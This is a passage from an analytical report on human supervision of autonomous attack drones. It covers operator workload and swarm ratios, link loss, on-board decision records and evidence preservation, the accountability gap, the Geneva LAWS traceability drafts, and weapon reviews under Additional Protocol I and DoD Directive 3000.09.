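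That figure offers limited reassurance. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Visual workload is the most important thing to measure in someone reviewing targets on a screen. The noise meter also kept failing, and stress probably made some estimates too high.

The overload was also concentrated in the most demanding periods. When visitors came to watch and the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were above the threshold. One commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to assign vehicles and had to pick them by hand for each order. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came while the communications network was failing and the team had switched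 to 30 simulated vehicles. A bad link can evidently overload a commander who is supervising well under 100 vehicles.

### Swarm studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies look more closely at what a supervisor still knows as the number of drones rises. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset with a three-dimensional map and asked them to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute test three times, hid the display and asked, for example, how many drones had stopped working automatically and why.

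| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | about 480 |

The last column, which multiplies the number of drones by the points each one covered, rises steeply while the pilots' awareness falls. A commander who judged the 15-drone team only by its output would consider it a great success. The pilots were more cautious, and one would supervise 15 drones only in a simulator. Six people are too few to establish a safe number, but in this test most of the loss of awareness had already occurred at ten drones.

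Pilots supervising 15 drones tended to leave the autopilot alone and respond to alerts. This is sensible when the problem is a lost satellite signal. But in an attack, an operator who responds only to alerts will miss errors that don't trigger one, such as a bus that the software has labelled as a military truck with high confidence.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how changes in the number of drones affect the person watching them. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. When the group grew by eight drones from one clip to the next, accuracy fell compared with clips where the number stayed the same. A small reduction brought some relief, but people still tended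 to rate the task as at least as hard as when the number had been at the lower level from the start. An operator who has just handled a rush of requests may therefore not have recovered when the next request arrives, although watching coloured dots is very different from supervising an attack.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what an operator has to know to guide a robot swarm to a target, including the target's position, how many robots are near it, how they are spread out and how much time remains. This information is appropriate for steering, but an operator approving an attack would also have to know what the target is and who is standing beside it.

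### Ratios in use and in planning

Few figures from real operations are public. Mukhina reports one pilot for every five bombers in Lasar's Group, the Ukrainian unit that puts a whole raid under one operator. Ukraine is making both its drones and its ground robots more autonomous so that one person can run several.

Five bomber drones could be easy or impossible for one operator to supervise properly, depending on the raid. If all five are heading for an ammunition depot planners chose beforehand, the operator has one target to think about. If each is looking for vehicles on a different road, the operator may have five to think about at once. An inspector should therefore count both the drones and the decisions the operator has to make in the busiest minute.

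The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes group control already in use at the front, but for cargo drones rather than attack drones. It doesn't give the number of drones per operator. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans the routes, and the drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

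Launching the drones one after another makes this arrangement much easier to supervise. If each drone needs two minutes of manual control and they arrive at least two minutes apart, one person can control them all in turn. An attack unit could space its drones the same way, but not if it wanted them all to strike at once.

American practice has started from at least one operator per aircraft. According to *GURU* (2026), US civil rules still forbid one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, and DARPA described the same minimum for military aircraft. DARPA's CODE programme then had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications switched off. While communications were off, the commander could not have supervised the aircraft, so the ratio of one person to several aircraft describes only who had planned the mission.

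Readers can't infer the ratio of drones to supervisors from the word "swarm" either. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war and criticises its routine use for large Shahed attacks. Fifty drones on separate preset routes may arrive together even though they exchange no information and nobody is watching them.

### Grouping, ranking, capping and adding supervisors

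Grouping lets an operator give one order to several drones. If a 15-second order covers five drones, each drone takes up only 3 seconds of the operator's time. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the fan-out is then 60/3 + 1 = 21. Two pilots in the study by Xu and colleagues asked for such groups, for example one for each building.

Approving several drones' plans at once works well for routes and search areas. It can also work for targets that the operator can see together, such as five armoured vehicles in one column. But if five drones have found five vehicles in different streets, a button that approves all five targets saves time only by letting the operator skip looking at each street.

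Ranking the requests doesn't give the operator more time to review them. In the earlier example, the operator still reviews only two of the ten targets. If two of the ten are wrong and the order is random, the operator has a 38 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the wrong ones and about a 2 per cent chance of seeing both. Putting the targets with the lowest recognition scores first should improve those odds, but a bus mislabelled with a high score would move to the end of the list, and the operator would not review it.

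Ranking by the time left to abort is more dependable, because it needs only the drone's speed and distance. With either ranking, somebody has decided in advance what the operator will look at. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, points out that what operators see is already filtered, scored and prioritised, and therefore treats the design of the display as a moral choice. The commander should know which order the software uses and what happens to the requests at the bottom. If those drones hold back, they miss a few targets, but if they attack anyway, the ranking only determines which attacks a person can check.

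A cap on simultaneous attacks makes the drones wait for the operator. Suppose a drone takes 20 seconds to reach its target after lock, the signal delay is 2.5 seconds, the drone needs 2 seconds to turn away, and the operator needs 10 seconds to review an attack. The operator then has 15.5 seconds to order an abort, which is enough time for one review but not two. If the unit wants a person to check every attack after lock, it must therefore cap each operator at one attack at a time.

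Under that cap, ten attacks would take at least 200 seconds. The first explosion would warn the enemy, and the remaining drones would have to circle within range of air defences. The cap is still the best of the four remedies where civilians may be present, because it guarantees time for a review without requiring more staff. But unlike a preset limit on the total number of attacks, it depends on the link, because the next drone has to receive a signal before it may begin. A drone that loses contact while waiting must keep waiting or break off, because the cap fails if it attacks.

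More supervisors would allow more attacks at once. Five people could review ten targets in 20 seconds if each reviewed two, but having one person for every two targets gives up most of the staff savings that made group control attractive. Several raids could share a pool of reviewers if their busy periods fell at different times, but anyone joining a raid partway through would first have to work out what was happening. Cummings and Mitchell identify this reorientation time as a cost but could not measure it separately. If it took 10 seconds, each newcomer would finish only one review in 20 seconds, and the unit would need ten of them.

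Two commanders briefly shared command during the last OFFSET shift. A second team was operating its own robots in the other half of the town, so the two commanders split the southern half, one taking the west and the other the east. They had 140 real vehicles ready for launch and spoke to each other when they worked near their boundary. One felt that sharing had lowered the workload, and that commander's estimated workload stayed below overload throughout. The other felt busier because of the talking and having to work out who had caused what. The researchers recorded workload data only for the commander who found it easier, so we can't tell from the measurements whether sharing helped the pair overall.

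### When only part of the swarm is in contact

The more drones there are, the less often all of them are in contact. If each of ten drones has a working link 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten are in contact about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Real failures are less independent, because one jammer or hill can cut off several drones at once, but a supervisor who waits for a complete picture will still usually not get one.

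Suppose a supervisor is in contact with six of ten drones. The supervisor knows what those six are reporting, where the other four last were, and which limits and lost-link rules were loaded before launch. The four silent drones may have crashed, or they may be circling or diving at something. They send no requests, so a short queue on the screen may mean that little is happening or that the supervisor has lost contact with the drones that are attacking.

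A display can make this worse by showing old positions as if they were current. During one network failure in the OFFSET trials, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the team went on giving orders. One commander said afterwards, "We were flying blind." After half a minute, an attack drone flying at 25 metres a second would be 750 metres from the place shown on the map.

An order to abort all ten attacks creates a similar problem. If only six drones confirm it, the other four may not have received it, or they may have aborted but been unable to reply, because the uplink and downlink can fail separately. Until the supervisor knows, the safe assumption is that all four are still attacking, which means warning friendly troops and holding back other drones that would fly to the same places.

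Drones that can communicate with each other may give the supervisor some of the missing information. A drone still in contact could relay a report from one that has lost contact, or film the truck that the silent drone is about to hit. The supervisor would need to see when the report was made and whether an abort command could travel back by the same route. Software may also reassign a silent drone's target to another drone. The supervisor approved that attack earlier, based on another drone's picture, so the replacement should request approval again if it can. Otherwise, both drones may attack, with the second arriving as people come to help the wounded.

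Many drones may regain contact at once, for example when a jammer switches off. If eight drones reappear together, each with a target, the supervisor would face the kind of sudden increase that made people less accurate in the experiment by Hunt and colleagues. The software could show the supervisor their requests one at a time, provided that the drones still waiting do not attack in the meantime.

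The ratio on a unit's staffing plan can therefore be badly misleading after an accident. If one of the four silent drones hits a bus, the supervisor listed on the plan will have had no picture of the bus and no way to stop the attack. Longo warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless the organisation has assigned responsibility clearly. An investigator should count only the drones that the supervisor could see and stop at the time. In this case the ratio is one to six, with four drones unsupervised. None of the group of about six Russian drones that reached Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was supervised, because they had no antennas for contact with an operator.

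## Keeping records of decisions made on board

While a drone's downlink works, its ground station can record the picture the operator sees, the flight data and any on-screen menus. This recording stays on the ground, so it survives the attack. Such footage helped the Commission of Inquiry establish what Russian operators did in Kherson. If the downlink fails, the recording stops. The fullest evidence of what the drone detected after that, and why it attacked, is then stored on the drone itself, which explodes when it attacks.

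Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, warns in Small Wars Journal that drones with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. That makes it very hard to review an attack, check that it complied with the law of war or work out who was responsible, and makes violations easier to deny. In the unconfirmed Ukrainian test of 2024, for instance, the ten drones reportedly cut their link before they searched for targets.

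### What can survive a one-way attack

The most durable evidence is the copy of the mission file that planners normally keep on the ground. It contains the instructions and limits they loaded into the drone. The file shows which areas and kinds of object the drone could attack, but not what it found there. A unit can easily lose the file by saving each new mission over the last one.

The last pictures that reached the operator are kept only if someone switched the recorder on. They are valuable if a pilot locked the drone onto a target before the link failed, because they show the object the pilot chose. If the software searched for its own target, they may show only an empty road several kilometres from the target.

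A drone that crosses a jammed area may regain contact and send a short report, but one that breaks off its attack and climbs away is much more likely to do so than one that dives into a target. A unit that relies on these reports could have good evidence about aborted attacks and almost none about completed ones.

Footage from a second drone can show what the first one hit and who was nearby. It is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the attacking drone's software, but it can't show how that software classified the target. The enemy may also hold footage. The video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone showed the menu for confirming the target and the change to "Attacking".

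The explosion usually destroys most of the electronics, but data can sometimes survive if the warhead fails, the drone crashes early or a memory chip outlasts its circuit board. Even without data, the parts can show what the drone could or could not do, as the missing antennas on the Zaporizhzhia drones did.

Each side tends to hold only part of this evidence. The attacker has the mission file and the last pictures, the defender has the wreckage and the witnesses, and neither has much reason to help the other. An investigator may therefore get a memory chip without the flight's limits, or the limits without proof of what the drone hit.

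### What a useful decision record contains

A decision record shows what the drone detected, which rules it applied and why it attacked. The table lists the main entries and what an investigator could learn from each.

| Entry | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Whether the drone ran approved software, and which version testers need to repeat the detection | Whether that version was good enough |
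| Loaded limits and their author | What the drone could attack, where and when, and who decided this | Whether the author had good information |
| Last human view | What a person saw while still able to cancel, and how old that view was at impact | What changed afterwards |
| Detected class and confidence score | What the software classified the object as | What the object really was |
| Tracking history | Whether the drone followed one object or jumped to another | Why it jumped |
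| Rule that permitted the attack | Whether the drone was carrying out a pilot's choice or selecting a target itself | Whether anybody should have approved that rule |
| Times and positions | The order of lock, link loss and impact, and whether the drone was inside its boundary | Errors in the clock or navigation |

The software version matters because a drone's name is a poor guide to its behaviour on a given day. Mako points out that military institutions write rules for equipment they buy once and then maintain, but a software update a week later could greatly expand what a weapon can do. Two drones from the same crate might therefore have different target classes or rules for a lost link.

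The record should contain the limits loaded before launch and those in force at the moment of attack. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS called on states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. An investigator could check this by comparing the two sets.

The entry recording which rule the drone followed makes it possible to distinguish attacks that look the same from outside. Suppose a drone destroys a truck after losing its link. It may have stayed locked onto the truck a pilot selected, chosen the truck itself in an area where it was allowed to attack, or lost sight of one truck behind some trees and locked onto another. A person chose the destroyed truck only in the first case, and the wreckage or a video of the explosion would not show which case it was.

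To combine the drone's log with the ground station's accurately, an investigator needs to know the difference between their clocks. If the ground station's clock is 5 seconds ahead and the investigator doesn't correct for it, a drone flying at 25 metres a second will be misplaced by 125 metres. If the drone locked on to a target 3 seconds after the link failed, the combined log will show the lock-on 2 seconds before the failure, which could make it look as though a pilot was still watching. The ground station and drone should compare clocks before launch and store the difference.

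Longo, who writes mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, wants audit systems to record the reasons available at the time as well as the outcomes. For an attack drone, this would include the pictures a commander used to judge that an area was empty, and when they were taken. Otherwise, an investigator who knows that a family died there may find it hard to judge fairly what the commander could have known.

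Longo also wants reviews to distinguish incompetence or overload from deliberate rule-breaking, and both from reasonable disagreement about the rule. An overloaded operator may need fewer drones, an operator who ignored an order may deserve punishment, and a bad rule needs changing. A log that contains only "target engaged" would not help reviewers tell these cases apart.

### Why a confidence score does not explain the attack

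To produce a confidence score, many classifiers first calculate a raw score z for each class they know, then convert the raw scores into percentages with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the software has only three classes, truck, tank and car, and gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. It converts these scores into confidence percentages, with 94 per cent for "truck". But the three percentages always add up to 100, so the figure means only that the object resembles a truck much more than a tank or car. An ambulance or a combine harvester could produce the same raw scores, and the software would also label it a truck with 94 per cent confidence, unless the designers had added a class for other objects.

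Testers have to measure how often the software is right when it gives a score of 94 per cent, because it may not be right 94 times out of 100. They do this by collecting many detections with about that score and counting the correct ones. They might find that 90 in 100 were trucks in summer but only 70 in 100 in snow. Getting the same score in many frames doesn't show that a detection is correct either, because the software could make the same mistake in all 600 frames of a 20-second attack at 30 frames a second.

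Even a reliable score indicates only what the object is. Whether the drone attacks also depends on the minimum score, the permitted area and the rule for attacking without a link. The object in the example qualifies for attack if the minimum is 90 per cent, but not if it is 95. Someone set that minimum, so an investigator who has only the score is missing the human decision that determined whether the object qualified.

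If the original picture survives, testers can run it through the same model with the same settings, then change one thing at a time, for example by covering the red cross on a vehicle's roof. If the label and score stay the same, the cross probably had little effect on the result. This test doesn't explain everything that happened inside the model, but it is much better evidence than the score alone.

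### Sending the record before impact

Since the drone will probably destroy its own memory, the safest place for the record is somewhere else. A weak radio or satellite connection may still carry a little data when it can't carry video. Suppose it carries 10 kilobits a second and the drone has 3 megabytes of pictures, or 30 pictures of 100 kilobytes each. A byte is 8 bits, so the pictures take

3,000 × 8 / 10 = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes

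Over a link that carries 10 kilobits a second, a drone can send a 2-kilobyte written summary in 1.6 seconds, but sending the pictures would take 40 minutes. At 25 metres a second, the drone flies 40 metres while it sends the summary and would fly 60 kilometres while it sent the pictures.

Most of the entries in the table fit in two kilobytes. A drone that stores its target's position twice a second for 20 seconds records 40 positions. At 20 bytes each, they take up 800 bytes, which leaves 1,200 for the software version, a reference to the mission file, the class, the score, the rule and the times.

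Such a summary contains the software's conclusion but nothing to check it against. If the software mistook a bus for a truck, the summary will read "truck". Adding one small picture of the target would greatly improve the summary. A 20-kilobyte picture takes 16 seconds to send, so the picture and summary just fit into the 20 seconds that a drone needs to reach a target 500 metres away. If the connection fails 300 metres from the target, the drone has only 8 seconds to send both, which limits the picture to 8 kilobytes.

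The drone also has to send the summary in stages, because a message sent when it locks on to a target can't include what happens later. It could send the main entries immediately and then a 100-byte update every second, each taking 0.08 seconds to send. The last update received would show roughly when the connection failed and what the drone was tracking then.

Repeating a message helps if the connection is patchy. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of getting through, five attempts give a chance of

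1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

This assumes that the attempts fail independently, which they won't if one jammer blocks them all. A second drone outside the jammed area might still receive the message and carry it home.

### Tampering, storage and access

The unit that stores a decision record may be the one under investigation, so an outsider needs a way to detect changes to the record. One method is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. A common hash is 32 bytes long, so the drone in the example could send it in under 0.03 seconds.

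If pictures are too large to transmit, a drone could send a hash of them instead. If somebody later recovers the pictures from the wreckage, investigators can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has altered them. A unit could also send a higher headquarters a hash of each mission file before launch, which would reveal whether anyone redrew the boundary in the file after an accident.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. If false satellite signals misled the drone about its position, the record will contain the wrong position and the hash will still match. A hash also doesn't prevent anyone from deleting a file. Numbering the missions in sequence helps, because a unit that can produce files 56 and 58 has to explain what happened to 57.

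Storage costs are a poor reason for deleting records. A million summaries of 2 kilobytes each take up 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and a million sets of pictures at 3 megabytes each take up 3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Video needs far more space, because a 20-minute flight recorded at 5 megabits a second produces 750 megabytes, and a million flights produce 750 terabytes. An army could reasonably keep every summary and mission file for many years and delete uneventful video sooner, provided it allows time for complaints, since survivors in occupied territory may be unable to report an attack for months or years.

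The army also has to make sure somebody keeps the old software. If a manufacturer replaces its model every two weeks and deletes the previous version, testers can't repeat a detection from last year, even with a perfect record of the version number.

Here too, the evidence may be split between the armed forces, which have the mission files and ground recordings, and the manufacturer, which may have the models, the training data and the tools for reading the drone's memory. Türkiye said in Geneva that nothing in the group's final report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026.

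Investigators can answer many questions without the source code by running the sealed software on the recovered pictures and seeing what it detects. But if only the manufacturer can do this, it is investigating its own product. A buyer could avoid this by requiring the manufacturer to deposit a working copy of each version with an independent laboratory.

### Reasons not to record

Armies have reason to be wary of records, because a captured memory chip could reveal the launch site, the route and the classes of object that the drone attacks. Encryption reduces this danger, especially if the drone carries only the key for encrypting the record and the unit keeps the key for decrypting it. Transmitting a summary may also help the enemy locate the drone. The enemy has less time to react if the drone stays silent until just before impact.

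As with the lost-link rule, secrecy is a good reason to limit who can see a record, but not to withhold it from a military investigator with the right clearance, and even less to avoid making a record at all.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with because the people who decide what the drone records may be the ones the record could incriminate. Manufacturers may also worry about lawsuits and lost sales. But a record can also clear someone. If a pilot locked onto a tank and the software later switched to a passing van, the pilot couldn't prove it without a record.

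Longo notes that logs, replays and performance displays can influence operators' willingness to intervene, and warns that employers may use fatigue-monitoring data for promotion or discipline. To avoid discouraging operators from aborting attacks, reviewers should examine completed attacks as routinely as aborted ones.

Armies and manufacturers have a strong reason to keep some footage, because they can train recognition software on it. But a collection made for training can be nearly useless to investigators, who want the whole sequence from a particular attack, however poor the pictures are. Developers want clear and varied pictures, so they may discard near-duplicates and blurred frames, cut out the surroundings and remove times and locations.

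Correcting the software's image labels can destroy evidence. Suppose the software labels a bus as a military truck and the drone attacks it. A developer who later finds the picture will change the label to "bus" so that the next version learns from the mistake. If the correction overwrites the old label, the evidence of the error is lost. Keeping the original file separately would prevent this at very little cost.

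### The accountability gap

Longo describes the traditional view of responsibility as one in which a person intends something, decides to do it, acts and causes a result. An autonomous system spreads these steps over many people. After an accident, the designers can say they built only an early framework, the testers can say the system met every requirement, the managers can say they relied on experts, and the operator can say the system acted by itself. The system itself can't be held responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and critics of autonomous weapons often call it the "accountability gap".

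Longo follows Santoni de Sio and Mecacci in dividing the responsibility gap into four problems. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, nobody who can explain the decision, no explanation from public institutions to citizens, and nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. Decision records mainly help with explanation, and sometimes with assigning blame.

The usual argument against a responsibility gap is that commanders and states remain responsible for the weapons they use. The December draft of the Geneva text likewise stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Michael Carey agrees in his article for the Lieber Institute that a commander who uses an autonomous system is using a weapon and keeps all the usual obligations. But he adds that responsibility is meaningful only if it attaches to a judgement the commander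 actually made.

The reply works well when the facts are available. If the mission file shows that a commander authorised autonomous attacks in an inhabited village without checking for residents, what the software calculated a second before impact hardly matters, and nobody could credibly argue that the drone's autonomy excused the commander.

Assigning responsibility for an attack is much harder without a record of what happened. Suppose a drone hits a bus, eight people die and no record survives. If the commander authorised attacks in an area that contained a busy road, that would point to the commander. If the software mistook the bus for a troop carrier, that would point to whoever approved the software. If the drone drifted outside its boundary, the fault perhaps lies with whoever certified its navigation. If it lost its lock on a real military truck, there may be no serious fault by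 anyone. The drone may even have belonged to the other side.

Saying that the commander is responsible doesn't distinguish between the first four explanations. It usefully identifies someone who must answer questions, but it doesn't show that the commander did anything wrong, so a fair tribunal could not convict on that basis. Holding the state responsible doesn't require finding a guilty individual, but someone must still show that its drone hit the bus and that the attack broke the law.

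Missing records also make patterns harder to see. Suppose a unit's drones make 100 attacks, 60 leave a record, and 6 of those 60 hit civilian vehicles. The true total could be from 6 to 46. Assuming the same error rate for the other 40 attacks would give a total of 10, but that assumption would be unsafe if the unit had deleted the embarrassing files or if the drones worked worst where jamming was heaviest.

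The reply could still work if the commander were responsible for the record as well as the attack. Jamming may excuse a missing picture from the last few seconds, but not a missing mission file, because that file never had to leave the ground. Even if an investigator can't establish why the drone hit the bus, they can show that the unit failed to keep the file, and a commander could be disciplined for that alone. This would give units a reason to preserve evidence, though the families of the dead would still not learn what happened.

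Records can also create a false appearance of responsibility. Longo warns that traceability requirements may "merely demonstrate control on paper". A file might name an author for each of 300 areas opened to attack, while the recorded times show that one officer approved them all in two hours, an average of 24 seconds each.

### What became of "traceability" in the Geneva drafts

For a time, the drafts in the UN talks on LAWS mentioned traceability. In a briefing note for the March session, the campaign group Article 36 (2025) listed it with predictability, reliability and explainability among the text's core elements of human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) quotes the wording, which required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

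The draft of 18 December 2025 no longer contained that sentence. Instead, states were to ensure that those responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. The draft required effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations, but it did not require anyone to keep the data those investigations would need. At an online consultation on 28 January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore the deleted sentence. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that several participants made similar complaints about missing language.

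According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the July draft report again required traceability in how the weapons operate, along with predictability, reliability and explainability. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states on 1 September to keep these provisions.

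Some delegations disliked the terms. Australia said that using words with separate technical meanings was a challenge, according to a United Nations transcript. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept the disputed paragraph 39 but added clarifications. He acknowledged that some delegations did not accept its terminology as agreed language under the law of war, while many others attached great importance to it. He did not list the disputed terms, but his description fits the paragraph on traceability.

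The group adopted its report the next day, and In den Bosch presented it about a week later. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons, but did not mention traceability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. These statements don't show whether the word "traceable" survived, so anyone relying on it would need to check the adopted report.

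The word "traceable" would not have achieved much by itself. In software engineering, it can mean that developers can link each part of a program to the requirement it fulfils. It can also mean that someone can reconstruct a decision, or that a harmful result can be traced to a responsible person. A manufacturer could satisfy the first meaning with design documents and still sell a drone that stores nothing about its attacks. The earlier wording also made the weapon's effects traceable to the people responsible for using it, and did not mention outside investigators or victims.

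States have until 2028 to work on a possible agreement but have not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If they want traceability to help investigators, they will have to specify what a drone must record, how long its users must keep the record and who may see it.

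## Checking the weapon against the law of war and government policy

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and they may not launch the attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. During the attack, somebody must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as an ambulance does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

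Russia, Ukraine and Britain are parties to the Protocol, while the United States and Türkiye are not. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In a 2005 study of customary law, the ICRC concluded that every party to a conflict must do everything feasible to cancel such an attack.

### A drone that nobody can recall

Suppose a commander sends a drone at 14:00 to search two square kilometres for armoured vehicles. The drone will search for 40 minutes without a link. At 14:10 a scout radios that a column of evacuees has entered the area. The commander might have to call off the attack if the drone had a working uplink, but without one may know that the attack has become unlawful and still be unable to stop it. Such a weapon seems to prevent the commander from fulfilling the duty to cancel.

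The usual reply is that armies have always used weapons they can't call back. A gunner who fires and then sees a bus pull up beside the target can't stop the shell, yet nobody concludes that artillery is unlawful. The same is true of the Javelin and many other missiles. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel it. On that reading, the commander has not broken the duty at 14:10.

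That is a good defence of what the commander failed to do at 14:10, but not of the decision to launch at 14:00. The commander knew then that nobody could recall the drone for 40 minutes, and had to take this into account when verifying the target and estimating civilian harm. Both are harder with a searching drone than with a shell, partly because the drone flies for longer. If something that would make the attack unlawful happens in the area once every two hours on average, the chance that it happens during a 30-second shell flight is

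1 − e^(−30/7,200) ≈ 0.4 per cent

During a 40-minute search, the chance is about 28 per cent.

A searching drone picks its target after launch, so nobody can verify that target beforehand, however careful the planning. This is a more serious problem than the drone's longer flight. A cruise missile that covers 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour is in the air for 75 minutes, and armies lawfully fire such missiles at bridges and refineries. Planners can verify those targets before launch because they have already chosen what the missile will hit. For the drone, only strict limits on where and what it may attack can partly make up for the lack of verification.

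The words "becomes apparent" are also difficult to apply when a drone's camera records a red cross on a vehicle but no person sees the picture. On a narrow reading, nothing has become apparent to anyone, so a force would have an incentive to avoid finding out. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and planners may be at fault if they could feasibly have programmed the drone to break off when it detects a red cross but did not.

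A reviewer should also ask why there was no link. What is feasible depends partly on military circumstances, so a crew that keeps its radio silent because the enemy shells any transmitter has a reasonable case for operating without one. The case is much weaker for a crew that had a fibre-optic drone with enough range but chose an unrecallable one for convenience. A unit that programs its drones to break off an attack merely because the link has failed goes further than Article 57 requires.

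### Reviewing the weapon under Article 36

Article 57 applies to each attack, but Article 36 of the same Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

Because of the words "some or all", a review can end in a conditional approval. Lawyers might clear a drone to attack armoured vehicles in open country, with a search of no more than ten minutes, but not in towns. The people who load the mission file then need to know these conditions. If the review limits a search to ten minutes but the software accepts any value up to 60, they can still set a longer search than the lawyers approved.

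A drone that can both follow a truck a pilot has picked and search for trucks itself needs a review of each mode. Approval for the first doesn't cover the second, even if the same camera and processor do both jobs. The state should also review the combination when a brigade fits $70 guidance modules to its FPV drones, because the module changes what the weapon does after the link fails, even if the brigade thinks of it as an accessory.

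Software updates are harder to fit into the review process. If a manufacturer releases a new recognition model every two weeks and a full review takes six, the manufacturer will have replaced the model three times by the time the lawyers finish, so reviewing every version in full is unrealistic. The December 2025 draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for a review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Adding "truck" to a target list that contained only "tank" obviously qualifies. Retraining the software on the same classes might look minor but could still raise the share of buses it mistakes for troop carriers from 2 to 5 per cent. A sensible procedure would be to test every new version on the same pictures and send it back to the lawyers if its errors exceeded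 a fixed level.

The review may also have to cover equipment that isn't a weapon. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report describes LAWS by what a combination of components can do together. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, points out that a sensor or analysis program might therefore need an Article 36 review simply because it may contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon. Sari doubts that governments clearly intended this. In a small drone unit, for example, software on a reconnaissance drone may choose targets and pass them to attack drones, and a review of the attack drone alone would not cover that software.

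Some rules also depend on the type of weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegation in Geneva objected on 3 September 2026 to wording under which the law of war applies "regardless of the technology used", because mines and incendiary weapons have special rules. A drone that lands beside a road and attacks by itself when a vehicle passes might count as a mine, and reviewers would then have to apply the rules on mines as well.

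Article 36 has weaknesses as a safeguard because a state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. An outside investigator can ask whether a review took place and what conditions it set, but may never see the review itself. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, told the Geneva meeting on 4 September that each state would conduct legal reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

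### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is more specific about weapons that lose contact than either article is. Its general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Setting limits before launch can be one way to exercise that judgment.

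The directive requires semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons to keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or seek the operator's input. Testing, training and procedures must give sufficient confidence that the weapons will comply.

This affects even a drone whose pilot chose the target. Suppose a pilot locks onto a truck 500 metres away, the link drops, and the truck drives directly away at 50 kilometres an hour. A drone flying at 25 metres a second needs 45 seconds to catch it. By then the truck has travelled 625 metres, perhaps from an empty field into a village. The pilot chose the truck but may not have intended an attack in the village. To satisfy the directive, the drone needs a limit on how far or how long it may chase.

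Under a separate clause, if communications with a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform are degraded or lost, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. A drone may therefore finish an attack on the truck its pilot locked onto, but may not look for another truck. This is almost the same as the middle course between stopping every jammed drone and letting it choose its own target. The Russian program that Beskrestnov described, in which a jammed drone keeps searching until its fuel runs out, would violate this clause.

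The directive still allows the Pentagon to field a drone that searches for targets after losing its link, but treats it as an autonomous weapon. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its first use. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships from sudden attacks by striking equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

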